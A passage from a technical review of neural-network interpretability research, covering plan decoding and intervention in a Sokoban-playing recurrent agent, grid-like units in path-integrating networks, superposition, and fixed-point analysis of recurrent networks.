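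*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) uses a narrower term, a "causally represented plan". An agent has such a plan if a simple decoder can predict its future actions from its network state, and if changing the state so that the decoder predicts different actions makes the agent take those actions. An agent could meet this definition without comparing plans. The researchers reserve "search" for generating several full or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the best.

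The ForageWorld decoding is relevant only to the first of Bush and colleagues' conditions, and it predicts the agent's future positions rather than its future actions.

### Decoding plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player moves around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. An agent that thinks only one move ahead will often get stuck, so Sokoban is a good game in which to look for planning.

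Both groups studied the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a type of agent that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is model-free and has a recurrent network with three layers. The network processes each observation three times before the agent acts, and each pass is called a tick. The network's state is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square in each layer. Guez and colleagues had found that the agent solves more puzzles if it has extra time before its first move, which suggests planning but could have other explanations.

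Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe's possible outputs were up, down, left, right and never. The smallest probes used only the 32 activations at the square in question and had 160 weights, so they had little capacity to compute a solution themselves. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from a separate set of puzzles.

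Probes trained on the network's state did far better than probes trained on the raw picture of the board. Including the eight neighbouring squares greatly improved the raw-picture probes but barely helped the network-state probes, so the network's state at the relevant square already held the information. Because Sokoban has no hidden information, a powerful enough decoder could predict the agent's moves from the whole board by learning to play as the agent does. The comparison shows that the network had already done much of the computation needed for this prediction.

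Taufeeque and colleagues used similar probes on hard puzzles, which an agent cannot solve by pushing each box greedily towards a target. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. The lower figure for ForageWorld has the same horizon, but predicting box moves is much more informative because a box waiting to be pushed stays in the same place whatever the agent intends, so its position alone does not reveal which way it will move.

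The decoded plans also improved when the agent had extra computation before moving. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of each of 1,000 episodes, and the probes' predictions became more accurate over the 15 extra ticks. In some puzzles, the decoded route first ran into an obstacle and then changed to a longer route that worked.

The agent studied by Taufeeque and colleagues sometimes gained thinking time by walking in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduced its reward. Its decoded plans were worse at the start of these loops than at comparable moments in other episodes (a score of 51% against 68%). They also improved faster during the loops, although a worse plan has more room to improve. The researchers tested this more directly by giving the agent six steps of thinking time at the start, which eliminated about three-quarters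 of the early loops. When they replaced loops with the same number of thinking steps, the agent went on to follow the same path for at least 30 steps in 60% or more of the puzzles.

### Changing the decoded plan

To test whether the plans influence the agent, Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers then altered the network state *g* at particular squares by adding the weights *w* that a probe had learned for a given label:

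*g*′ = *g* + *w*

They added the "never" weights at squares on the short route, and the weights for one direction at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as a success if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. As a control, they used random weights of a similar size. They made 200 puzzles with two routes for the agent and 200 with two routes for a box by rotating and reflecting 25 original puzzles of each type.

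| Layer altered | Agent's route: probe weights | Agent's route: random weights | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random weights worked surprisingly often, so disrupting the short route can sometimes be enough to make the agent take the long one, but their success varied widely between random probes. The probe weights were much more reliable, except for boxes in the first layer, where the advantage was smaller. The researchers specified a direction only at the start of the long route, and in the examples shown, the network filled in the rest of the new plan. This is hard to explain if the decoded arrows were only a by-product of the agent's decisions.

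These puzzles were simple and handmade. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a stricter test on standard hard puzzles, with about 24,000 data points. They changed the state just enough to raise the probe's output for the new direction to a chosen level, and counted how often the agent's action changed to match. Because the agent often would not push a box into an unrecoverable position, they also calculated a best case, counting a success if any of the three alternative directions worked.

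| What the probe predicts | Prediction score (F1, %) | Average effect on actions (%) | Best case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The F1 score combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. The probes for the next box and the agent's direction predicted the future fairly well, but changing the information they decoded hardly affected the agent's behaviour. Decoding alone might have led the researchers to take all of these variables for parts of the plan. The evidence for ForageWorld comes only from decoding. A comparable experiment there would be to edit an agent's state so that it indicates a different destination food patch, and see whether the agent turns towards that patch.

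When the researchers stopped intervening to steer the agent towards a worse plan, it usually formed a better one and followed it.

### How the network builds a plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later found a way to read the plan without a probe. Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers, called channels, for every square. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and identified 59 "path channels", most of which correspond to movement in a particular direction. If the "right" channel for boxes is highly active at a square, the agent will probably push a box right from there. Some channels hold moves for the near future and others hold later moves, so the network can store plans for two boxes that will cross the same square at different times.

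The researchers tested this classification by erasing what the channels had carried over from the previous step, while letting the network recompute the channels from the current observation. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Because there are more path channels, the researchers also erased a random 37 of them, which still caused a 41.3% drop.

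Directly altering the box channels changed the agent's action as intended in 86.3% of cases, and directly altering the agent channels did so in 53.2%. The best-case results for the earlier probes were 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the agent. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes find a predictive representation rather than a causal one, arguing that the probes also gave weight to channels merely correlated with the plan. The difference is large for the agent's direction but within the margins of error for boxes, so the box probe seems to have found much of the causal representation too.

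The researchers also used the path channels to study how the network constructs a plan. The network applies the same small tables of weights, called kernels, at every square. Some kernels start a path next to a box or a target. Others extend it. For example, activity in the "right" channel at one square spreads to the next square to the right, and a matching kernel extends the path backwards from the target. Walls produce negative activity, which spreads back along a blocked path and erases it, leaving room for another route. Where two routes compete for the same box, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains active. When the researchers removed the kernels responsible for this competition, both routes stayed active.

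These kernels encode where a box ends up when the agent pushes it, so a model-free agent had learned part of a model of its environment. The researchers analysed one network in detail and found the same kinds of kernels in four others trained from different random starts. The agent had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but it solved a 40 by 40 puzzle after the researchers multiplied the strength of the path-extending kernels by 1.4.

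### Whether the agent evaluates its plans

Evaluation, the second of Bush and colleagues' conditions, is the hardest to establish. They based their case for it mainly on examples in which the decoded plan changed after it ran into a problem. Taufeeque and colleagues were more sceptical in their 2024 study. They could not find a representation of how good each plan was, and the puzzles that needed more thinking time were not the ones on which a standard search algorithm had to examine more positions. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search by comparing the values of several plans.

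The competition between routes found in 2025 looks more like evaluation, but it is unusual because a path's activity does not depend on its length, even though the agent loses reward with every step. Short routes tend to win because they connect a box to a target sooner, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. They argue that the agent is a real example of a "mesa-optimizer", a term Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a trained system that itself pursues goals through internal reasoning.

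Whether this is planning depends on whether a race between growing paths counts as evaluating them. The network has no separate step that scores complete plans and picks the best, but it does reject routes because they would require an impossible move. This is a limited form of evaluation by predicted consequences, so it seems fair to call it planning.

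## Single units that respond to places and other variables

Taufeeque and colleagues could read a Sokoban agent's plan from individual channels of its network, without a decoder. Neuroscientists have long looked for single cells that are this easy to interpret, and the best known are place cells and grid cells. In 2018 two groups reported grid-like units in artificial networks, and researchers have argued ever since about what produced them.

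### Firing maps, place cells and grid cells

Neuroscientists call a tuning curve for position a firing map or rate map. To make one for an artificial unit, researchers divide the arena into small squares, or bins, and average the unit's activation over all the time steps the agent spends in each bin:

*m*ᵢ(*x*) = (1/*N*ₓ) Σₜ *h*ᵢ,ₜ

Here *h*ᵢ,ₜ is the activation of unit *i* at time *t*, and the sum runs over the *N*ₓ time steps at which the agent was in bin *x*. *Impact of leaky dynamics on predictive path integration accuracy* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated arena 220 cm wide with bins 4.4 cm wide, so each unit's map had 2,500 values.

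The averaging hides anything else the unit responds to. Suppose an agent always walks east along the north wall and west along the south wall. A unit that responds only to walking east would have a bright strip along the north wall of its map, so the unit would appear to respond to place. Separate maps for each direction of travel would reveal the mistake if the agent had crossed the same bins in several directions.

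In a small enclosure, a place cell's map often has a single bright spot, but some place cells respond to as many as 20 locations, according to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022). Grid cells, discovered in 2005 in the entorhinal cortex (next to the hippocampus), have many spots that form a triangular lattice across the whole floor. The lattice is also called hexagonal because each spot has six nearest neighbours. Grid cells belong to a handful of groups called modules. Lattices in the same module have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another.

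*If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) explains why this arrangement suits path integration, keeping track of one's position by adding up one's own movements. Wherever the animal is on the floor, a step north moves the activity in a module to the cell whose lattice lies one step further north. Several modules together can also show which repeat of the lattice the animal is in. In a corridor, for example, one module might have three cells that repeat every three steps and another might have four cells that repeat every four. Each of the first 12 positions then has its own pair of active cells, so seven cells can distinguish positions that would otherwise need 12 place cells, and each step moves the activity in both modules on by one cell.

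### The grid score

To measure how grid-like a map is, researchers first compute its autocorrelogram. They shift a copy of the map by every possible distance and direction, and record how well the copy correlates with the original each time. For a hexagonal lattice, the result has a central peak with six others around it. They then cut out a ring containing the six peaks, rotate it, and correlate it with the unrotated ring. A hexagonal pattern matches itself after a turn of 60° or 120°, but not after 30°, 90° or 150°. Zhang and colleagues define the grid score as

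*GS* = (*r*₆₀ + *r*₁₂₀)/2 − (*r*₃₀ + *r*₉₀ + *r*₁₅₀)/3

where *r*₆₀ is the correlation after a 60° turn, and so on. With made-up but plausible correlations, the score separates hexagonal from square lattices:

| Lattice | *r*₃₀ | *r*₆₀ | *r*₉₀ | *r*₁₂₀ | *r*₁₅₀ | Grid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hexagonal | −0.3 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 1.2 |
| Square | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.9 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.4 |

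The score can also be high for a map that has triangular symmetry but no repeating pattern. Random noise sometimes scores well after smoothing, because smoothing leaves blobs of similar size at fairly regular distances. A good control is to score many maps of smoothed noise and check whether the network's units score higher.

### The first grid-like units

Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei trained recurrent networks to report the coordinates of a simulated animal from its movements. Some units developed lattice-like maps, though the lattices were often square, and others developed maps with parallel bands. Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind trained a larger network to output, at each moment, the activity that a set of simulated place cells would have at the animal's true position. Some units in a layer after the recurrent network had roughly hexagonal maps. Edvard Moser, one of the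 discoverers of grid cells, said the paper "came out of the blue, like a shot", as reported by Kwon in *Artificial Intelligence Mimics Navigation Cells in the Brain*.

Grid-like maps can appear without path integration, although both results seemed to show that path integration leads to grid cells. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (Li, Deng and Wang, 2020) found such maps in a network that worked out its location from single images of a room. The network could not path integrate because it had no memory. Li and colleagues concluded that grids are an effective code for many tasks. The grids may instead have come from the place-cell targets, which were the same kind that Banino and colleagues used. When Li and colleagues' simulated place cells covered only part of the room, a network could still learn its task well, but its units had no apparent grid structure.

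### A theory of the targets

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, set out a theory they had first presented in 2019. They argued that neither of the 2018 networks had true grid cells, because Cueva and Wei's lattices were square and the grid scores in Banino and colleagues' network were no higher than those of smoothed noise.

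Their own networks had place-cell targets with an inhibitory surround. Each simulated place cell was most active at its centre *c*ₖ and fell below its resting level in a ring around it:

*P*ₖ(*x*) = softmax(−‖*x* − *c*ₖ‖² / 2σ_E²) − softmax(−‖*x* − *c*ₖ‖² / 2σ_I²)

The softmax function scales the values to sum to 1 across all the place cells. σ_E is the width of the active centre, and σ_I, often twice as large, is the width of the surround. Researchers call this target a Difference of Softmaxes.

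The theory asks which firing map *g* would best help a network reproduce the targets. It looks for the map that minimises

‖*P* − *gg*ᵀ*P*‖² + σ(*g*), subject to *g*ᵀ*g* = 1

where *P* is the table of target activity, with a row for each location and a column for each place cell. The first term is the error in reproducing the targets, and σ(*g*) penalises negative activity.

For the first term alone, the best maps are the leading eigenvectors of *PP*ᵀ, the table of how similar the targets are at each pair of locations. If similarity depends only on the distance between two locations, these eigenvectors are approximately waves, which look like parallel stripes across the arena. The surround makes stripes of one particular spacing the most useful. Stripes in every direction are equally good, so the network could combine them in any way. The penalty on negative activity favours three sets of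 stripes at 60° to one another, which add up to a hexagonal lattice.

Sorscher and colleagues tested this in three architectures. Broad targets without a surround produced square lattices, and targets with a surround produced irregular patterns. Adding the constraint against negative values made the patterns hexagonal. One theory impressively accounts for all these cases, but one of the three architectures did not path integrate, and the equation contains no term for movement.

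### The objection from 11,000 networks

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) trained more than 11,000 networks on path integration, varying the architecture, targets and many other settings. Nearly 90% learned the task, but only about 10% had any grid-like units, according to the McGovern Institute.

The 10% figure depends on which settings Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so it is not a general estimate of how often path integration produces grids. If anything, it is too high, because they concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before and counted a network as grid-like if even one unit scored above the threshold.

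Whether a network developed grids depended heavily on its targets. Networks trained to output coordinates or the activity of Gaussian place cells, which have no surround, did not develop grids. Networks trained on Difference of Softmaxes targets did. Schaeffer and colleagues also tried a more general centre-surround target, the difference of two Gaussian curves, and searched the range of settings in which the theory predicts grids. Only one of 1,086 runs had higher grid scores than the Difference of Softmaxes networks, and two more runs with that run's settings but different random starts scored poorly.

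The researchers then gave the simulated place cells several fields of different sizes, which is more realistic. The networks still tracked position accurately, but the grids disappeared. Even the networks that did develop grids had only one module, and its spacing depended on the width the researchers had chosen for the simulated place fields. These results suggest that a researcher who had never heard of grid cells would have been unlikely to discover them by training a network to path integrate.

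### The rebuttals

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, replied that the results were consistent with their theory because grids had appeared exactly where it predicted them. According to Schaeffer's website, changing the target width from 12 cm to 11 or 13 cm eliminates the grids, but Sorscher and colleagues reported that the grids were robust across this range. They also released code for a network that developed square lattices from Gaussian targets.

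In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) examined that code. The network resembled Banino and colleagues' and randomly switched off half the units in one layer during training. When Schaeffer and colleagues reduced or removed this dropout, the lattices disappeared but the network path integrated just as well. They also repeated their test of target widths from 8 to 20 cm, using networks as large as those in the reply, and again found that the grids were highly sensitive to width. Preventing negative activity increased scores for both hexagonal and square lattices, but more for square ones, which contradicted the theory more directly.

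Both groups accept that the spatial structure of the targets largely determines whether grids appear, but they disagree about whether it is fair to say that networks trained to path integrate develop grid cells. Schaeffer and colleagues have the better case, since most of their networks learned to path integrate without developing grid cells. Their result doesn't show that path integration is irrelevant to grid cells in animals.

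### Where the dispute stands

Dorrell and Whittington think sensitivity to settings doesn't refute the theory, because the brain could use the settings that work. They are more concerned about the targets, because real place cells resemble Gaussian curves more closely than centre-surround ones. They also find that when a model only has to encode position, its grid units fall into two groups whose lattices differ in orientation by about 30°. When it also has to path integrate, the lattices line up, as they do within a module of real grid cells.

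They conclude that grids are the best solution when a network must encode position precisely, path integrate and keep its activity low and non-negative. Several models that meet these conditions have developed grids without centre-surround targets, and one, by Schaeffer and colleagues, developed several modules. No model yet reproduces all the main features of grid cells, including the cells that respond to a combination of place and direction.

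Peer reviewers objected that the review overstated the experimental evidence linking grid cells to path integration, and Dorrell and Whittington agreed to soften the claim. One reviewer also pointed out that some of this research is circular. If researchers adjust a model's settings until grids appear, they can't then use the grids as strong evidence that grid cells serve the function they trained the model to perform.

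Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, trained a network of 2,048 units without place-cell targets. The network learned to predict its next sensory input from its turning, its speed and a noisy, partly hidden version of its current input. As in the brain, each unit could excite other units or inhibit them, but not both. The network developed 307 place-like units and 58 grid-like ones. Without the constraint on excitation and inhibition, it developed only three grid-like units.

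The number of grid-like units depended greatly on the threshold. Wang and colleagues counted 58 units with a grid score above 0.3, but 542 with a score above 0.1. They argue that the lower threshold includes real lattices that are distorted near the walls, but it would also include more maps that are grid-like by chance. In ten networks trained from different random starts, the number of units above 0.3 averaged 30, with a standard deviation of 19. They also trained networks with 1,000 combinations of settings and found that grid-like and place-like units often occurred together, but they used the lower threshold for this analysis. A plot of all the grid scores alongside those of smoothed noise is more informative than any single count.

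### Grid-like units that do not path integrate

Even when a network has real grid-like units, it may not use them for path integration. Schøyen and colleagues (2023) studied virtual agents with both grid-like units and units whose maps had parallel bands. Dorrell and Whittington report that the band-like units seemed to do the path integration, and that the network could keep track of position without the grid-like ones.

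A later analysis by Chu and colleagues suggests a mechanism in which the network splits movement across the floor into two directions, with a set of band-like units for each. The units in each set behave as if they formed a ring, and a bump of activity moves round it as the agent moves in that set's direction. After a certain distance the bump returns to where it started, so each unit is active in evenly spaced bands across the floor. The grid-like units combine these bands because the training objective rewards grid-like patterns.

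In the leading models of the brain, by contrast, grid cells are essential to path integration, and measured connections between real cells fit those models. The artificial networks therefore seem to produce similar maps by a different mechanism.

So a unit's tuning can be a poor guide to its function. This was also true of selective units in image-recognition networks, and even transistors in a microprocessor have tuning curves.

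### Mixed responses and superposition

Some units, such as the collision-sensitive ones in Wijmans and colleagues' blind agents, respond to something easy to name. Polysemantic units are harder to label because they respond to several unrelated things. If a unit is active for legal phrases, Korean text and lists of ingredients, a researcher who has only looked at legal documents will mislabel it as a unit for legal phrases.

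One explanation for such units is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic demonstrated this in small networks in 2022. When features were rarely active, a network with two dimensions could store five of them, arranged like the corners of a pentagon:

| Feature | First unit | Second unit |
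|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| C | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| D | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| E | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Each unit responds to at least four of the five features, so neither unit has a simple meaning. The features can still be recovered by measuring how far the activity points in each feature's direction. If only A is active, the measurements are 1 for A, 0.31 for B and E, and −0.81 for C and D. Subtracting 0.31 and setting negative results to zero leaves only A.

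This procedure fails for some combinations of features. If A and C are active together, their activations add up to (0.19, 0.59), which points exactly in B's direction, so the procedure detects B, which is absent, and misses A and C. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once. It also works better in larger networks, because they have room for many directions that barely overlap. In a network with 512 units, the typical overlap between two random directions is about 1/√512, or 0.04, compared with 0.31 or 0.81 in the pentagon.

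For this reason, many researchers now look for meaningful directions instead of meaningful units, using tools such as linear decoders and sparse autoencoders. They can make a firing map for any direction as they would for a unit. The map needs the same controls, and perhaps stricter ones, because there are far more directions than units to search for a familiar pattern.

Single units can still be informative. The rule that activity can't be negative applies to each unit separately, so it favors codes that align with individual units. In Sorscher and colleagues' theory, this rule makes the lattices hexagonal. Dorrell and Whittington add that a few properties of single grid cells have been enough to rule out many theories.

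The population's activity may still have a more stable structure than the maps of its units. Within a grid module, the population's possible states form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, because moving far enough in any of the lattice's main directions returns the activity to where it began. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Principle of Isomorphism*, built a network whose activity had to lie on a torus and varied the size of the torus. The activity formed a torus at every size, but the units had hexagonal maps only at intermediate sizes. The maps were diffuse when the torus was small and closer to square when it was large.

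## Activity trajectories and fixed points in recurrent networks

Knowing that a population's activity lies on a torus doesn't explain how the activity moves around it. To study the movement, researchers treat a recurrent network as a dynamical system, which consists of a state and a rule that gives the next state:

*h*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*h*ₜ, *x*ₜ)

Here *h*ₜ is the network state and *x*ₜ is the input. If the input stays constant, the rule assigns every possible state an arrow, *F*(*h*, *x*) − *h*, and the activity trajectory follows these arrows. Researchers look for notable states, especially fixed points, where the arrow has zero length.

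A simple example is a network with one unit, no input and the rule *h*ₜ₊₁ = tanh(2*h*ₜ), where tanh is an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. If the activation starts at 0.1, it goes to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and 0.94, and settles at about 0.96. If it starts at −0.1, it settles at about −0.96. If it starts at exactly 0, it stays there, but any small disturbance moves it towards 0.96 or −0.96. These three values are the network's fixed points, and the unit can store one bit of information because two of them are stable.

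Nobody can draw the arrows of a flow field for a network with hundreds of units, so researchers project the activity onto a few dimensions, search for fixed points numerically and study how the network behaves near them.

### Projecting the activity

The usual projection is principal component analysis (PCA). It finds the direction in which the recorded states vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. If *H* is the table of states with each column's mean subtracted, these directions are the eigenvectors of *H*ᵀ*H*. Multiplying an eigenvector by *H*ᵀ*H* only stretches or shrinks it, by a factor called the eigenvalue. Dividing that eigenvalue by the sum of all the eigenvalues gives the direction's share of the variance. Researchers then plot the activity trajectory along the first two or three components.

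These plots often show smooth, simple curves, but so does PCA of a random walk. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that for a long walk in a space with many more dimensions than the walk has steps, principal component *k* explains 6/(π²*k*²) of the variance, and the walk's position along it at step *t* of *n* is proportional to cos(π*kt*/*n*).

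| Component | Share of variance | Running total | Shape over the whole walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.8% | 60.8% | Half a cosine wave |
| 2 | 15.2% | 76.0% | One cosine wave |
| 3 | 6.8% | 82.7% | One and a half cosine waves |

The first two principal components of a random walk vary over time approximately as cos(θ) and cos(2θ). Because cos(2θ) = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola, so activity that wandered at random would appear to sweep smoothly through an arc. This happens because points close together in time have similar activity, so the largest difference is between the beginning and the end.

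Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein studied how a network's weights change during training, but the mathematics applies to any series of points. A long recording from a small network violates the assumption that dimensions far outnumber steps, and a pull towards a resting state eventually spreads the variance more evenly across components. The safest control is therefore to simulate random walks with the same number of steps and units as the recording, and compare their principal components with those of the recording.

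PCA also ranks directions by variance, which can differ from their importance. If a network's output weights are ten times larger for one direction than for another, activity along the first direction will affect the output just as much with a hundredth of the variance. Hawes and Nolan (2024), in *Reverse engineering recurrent network models reveals mechanisms for location memory*, used rewards to train a network to run along a track and stop at a hidden location. The activity was low-dimensional and traced a ring that represented position. But traditional neuroscience methods did not identify a small group of units that were important for passing on the agent's velocity.

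### Searching for fixed points

The standard search comes from Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, which reached print in 2013. For a network that updates in steps, it minimises half the squared length of the arrow:

*q*(*h*) = ½‖*F*(*h*, *x*) − *h*‖²

This is like training, except that the computer adjusts the network's state instead of its weights. The researcher holds the input *x* constant, often at zero, and repeats the search from hundreds of states that the network visited while doing its task. A state where *q* reaches zero is a fixed point. *FixedPointFinder* (Golub and Sussillo, 2018) is a software package that automates the search.

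Running the network until it stops would find only the stable fixed points. It would miss saddle points, which attract activity along most directions and repel it along one or a few. In the one-unit network, it would miss the fixed point at 0, which separates the two memories.

Sussillo and Barak also kept slow points, where *q* is small but not zero, because a network can remember something for 30 seconds without a state that lasts forever. Some slow points attract activity from every direction except one, along which it moves slowly past. *A ghost mechanism* (2025) calls these "ghosts" because they can be remnants of fixed points that have disappeared. The analyst chooses the threshold for *q*, so it is worth checking that the results don't depend on that choice.

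Sussillo and Barak tried the method on a network of 1,000 units that had learned to remember the sign of the latest pulse on each of three inputs. This requires eight different memories. They found 26 fixed points, of which eight were stable, one for each memory. Most of the rest were saddle points with a single unstable direction. To test whether the network used these to switch between memories, they gradually increased the strength of one pulse. The activity passed closer to a saddle point each time, and then crossed to the other memory.

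Two of the fixed points had four unstable directions and no obvious use, so a fixed point's existence doesn't show that it matters. The pulses moved the activity in directions outside the first three principal components, so a plot of those components alone would not have shown what caused the switches.

### Eigenvalues and memory

Close to a fixed point *h*\*, a small deviation Δ*h* changes approximately according to a linear rule:

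Δ*h*ₜ₊₁ ≈ *J* Δ*h*ₜ, where *J*ᵢⱼ = ∂*F*ᵢ/∂*h*ⱼ

*J*, called the Jacobian, is a table of how strongly each unit's next activation depends on each unit's current one. Each step multiplies a deviation along an eigenvector of *J* by the corresponding eigenvalue λ. The deviation shrinks if |λ| is below 1 and grows if |λ| is above 1. If λ is complex, the deviation also rotates. In the one-unit network, *J* is the slope of the rule, which is 2 at the unstable fixed point and 0.17 at the stable ones.

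In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) convert each eigenvalue λ to a time constant, τ = |1/ln|λ||. For a shrinking deviation, τ is the number of steps the deviation takes to fall to about 37% of its original size.

| Eigenvalue | Time constant (steps) | Left after 10 steps | Left after 100 steps |
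|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.1% | Practically nothing |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 999.5 | 99% | 90% |

Small differences in an eigenvalue near 1 have a large effect on how long a memory lasts. A memory lasts about 100 steps when the eigenvalue is 0.99, but only about 1.4 steps when it is 0.5.

An attractor is a set of states that draws in nearby activity. Three kinds are common in this research:

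- A point attractor is a single stable fixed point, with every eigenvalue smaller than 1 in size. Several of them can store a choice between separate options.
- A line attractor is a row of fixed points with an eigenvalue of about 1 along the row and smaller ones across it. It can store a quantity, such as a running total.
- A ring attractor is a line attractor that closes on itself. It can store an angle, such as the direction in which an animal is facing.

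In trained networks, lines and rings usually consist of slow points, because an eigenvalue of exactly 1 would require perfectly tuned weights.

### A running total of positive and negative words

Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained recurrent networks to judge whether a review was positive or negative. They used four architectures and three datasets, and described one LSTM, trained on Yelp reviews, in detail. The first two or three principal components accounted for about 90% of the variance in its activity across 1,000 reviews. Untrained networks reading the same reviews needed far more components, so the low dimensionality resulted from training.

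With the input set to zero, the researchers found about 500 approximate fixed points along a curve. The curve lined up with the output weights, so moving along it changed the network's classification. The slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of about 100 words. The average review has about 175 words, so by the end the network would retain about 84% of the first word's effect along the slowest mode and about 17% along the next two.

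The linear approximation also gives the effect of a single word *x* on the state *k* words later:

Σₐ λₐᵏ *r*ₐ (*ℓ*ₐ · *J*ᵢₙₚ*x*)

*J*ᵢₙₚ*x* is the immediate change that the word makes to the network state. The left eigenvector *ℓ*ₐ measures how much of that change goes into mode *a*, one of the network's independent patterns of activity. The right eigenvector *r*ₐ is the direction in which the mode moves the state, and λₐᵏ is how much of the change in that mode remains after *k* steps.

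For the slowest mode, positive words such as "amazing" and negative words such as "horrible" pushed the state in opposite directions along the line, while neutral words hardly moved it. The network was adding up the positive and negative words. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found nearly the same mechanism in every architecture and dataset, although a simple recurrent network trained on Yelp reviews had an unstable oscillation.

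If the networks only added up words, they should be about as accurate as a "bag of words" classifier, which ignores word order.

| Dataset | Bag of words (%) | Simple recurrent network (%) | GRU (%) | LSTM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 93.4 | 93.0 | 95.8 | 95.1 |
| IMDB film reviews | 88.5 | 87.1 | 86.9 | 86.9 |
| Stanford film review sentences | 79.7 | 78.1 | 80.3 | 80.1 |

On the two film datasets, the recurrent networks had little or no advantage. On Yelp, the LSTM and the GRU, which also learns what to keep, were about two points better, so they probably used word order as well. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected that an undiscovered mechanism handles phrases such as "not bad".

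*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) looked for a line attractor in networks trained on an artificial task, in which "not" reversed the meaning of the next four words and "extremely" strengthened the next word. These networks also had one, along with faster modes that tracked the effects of "not" and "extremely" as they wore off. An analysis of only the slowest mode would have missed the faster ones.

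The linear approximation is also a poor replacement for the network. Its error was about 10% for a single step, but the errors accumulated over a review, and it classified reviews much less accurately than the LSTM. A linear model trained from scratch was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so the problem is the approximation rather than linear models in general.

According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), networks that sort text into *N* categories have attractors that form an (*N* − 1)-dimensional simplex, which is a line for two categories and a triangle for three.

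### Attractors shared between tasks

In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained each network on 15 tasks like those neuroscientists give to animals. In one task, the network receives a direction, remembers it during a delay and then responds in that direction. In another, it must respond in the opposite direction. Apart from noise, the input stays constant within each phase of a trial, so they could look for fixed points in each phase separately.

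During the delay, the network stored the direction on a ring attractor. When the signal to respond came, the ring rotated into dimensions of the network's activity that affected the output. To find out whether two tasks used the same ring, Driscoll and colleagues blended the tasks' inputs, (1 − α)*u*₁ + α*u*₂, raised α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and located the fixed points at each step. The ring moved smoothly from one task to the other, so they concluded that the tasks shared it. A sudden jump in the fixed points would not have shown that the tasks used separate rings, because the jump might not occur if the inputs were blended differently.

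They call such reusable structures "dynamical motifs". Much larger networks without noise also shared motifs, so limited capacity alone doesn't explain the sharing.

Learning experiments provide better evidence. The researchers trained a network on some of the tasks, then froze all of its weights and trained only a new input signalling an unfamiliar task, which was to remember a direction and respond in the opposite one. A network trained on just two tasks, one requiring opposite responses and one requiring memory, learned the new task about as well as a network trained on all 14 others. Networks trained on memory but not on opposite responses learned it much more slowly. The motifs identified from fixed points had therefore predicted what the network would learn easily.

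### Agents that track odour plumes

Insects often find food and mates by following a smell upwind. The wind breaks the odour plume into separate puffs, so an insect on the right course may still smell nothing for a while. Singh, van Breugel and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent behaviour and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking odour plumes*, trained agents on a simulated version of this problem.

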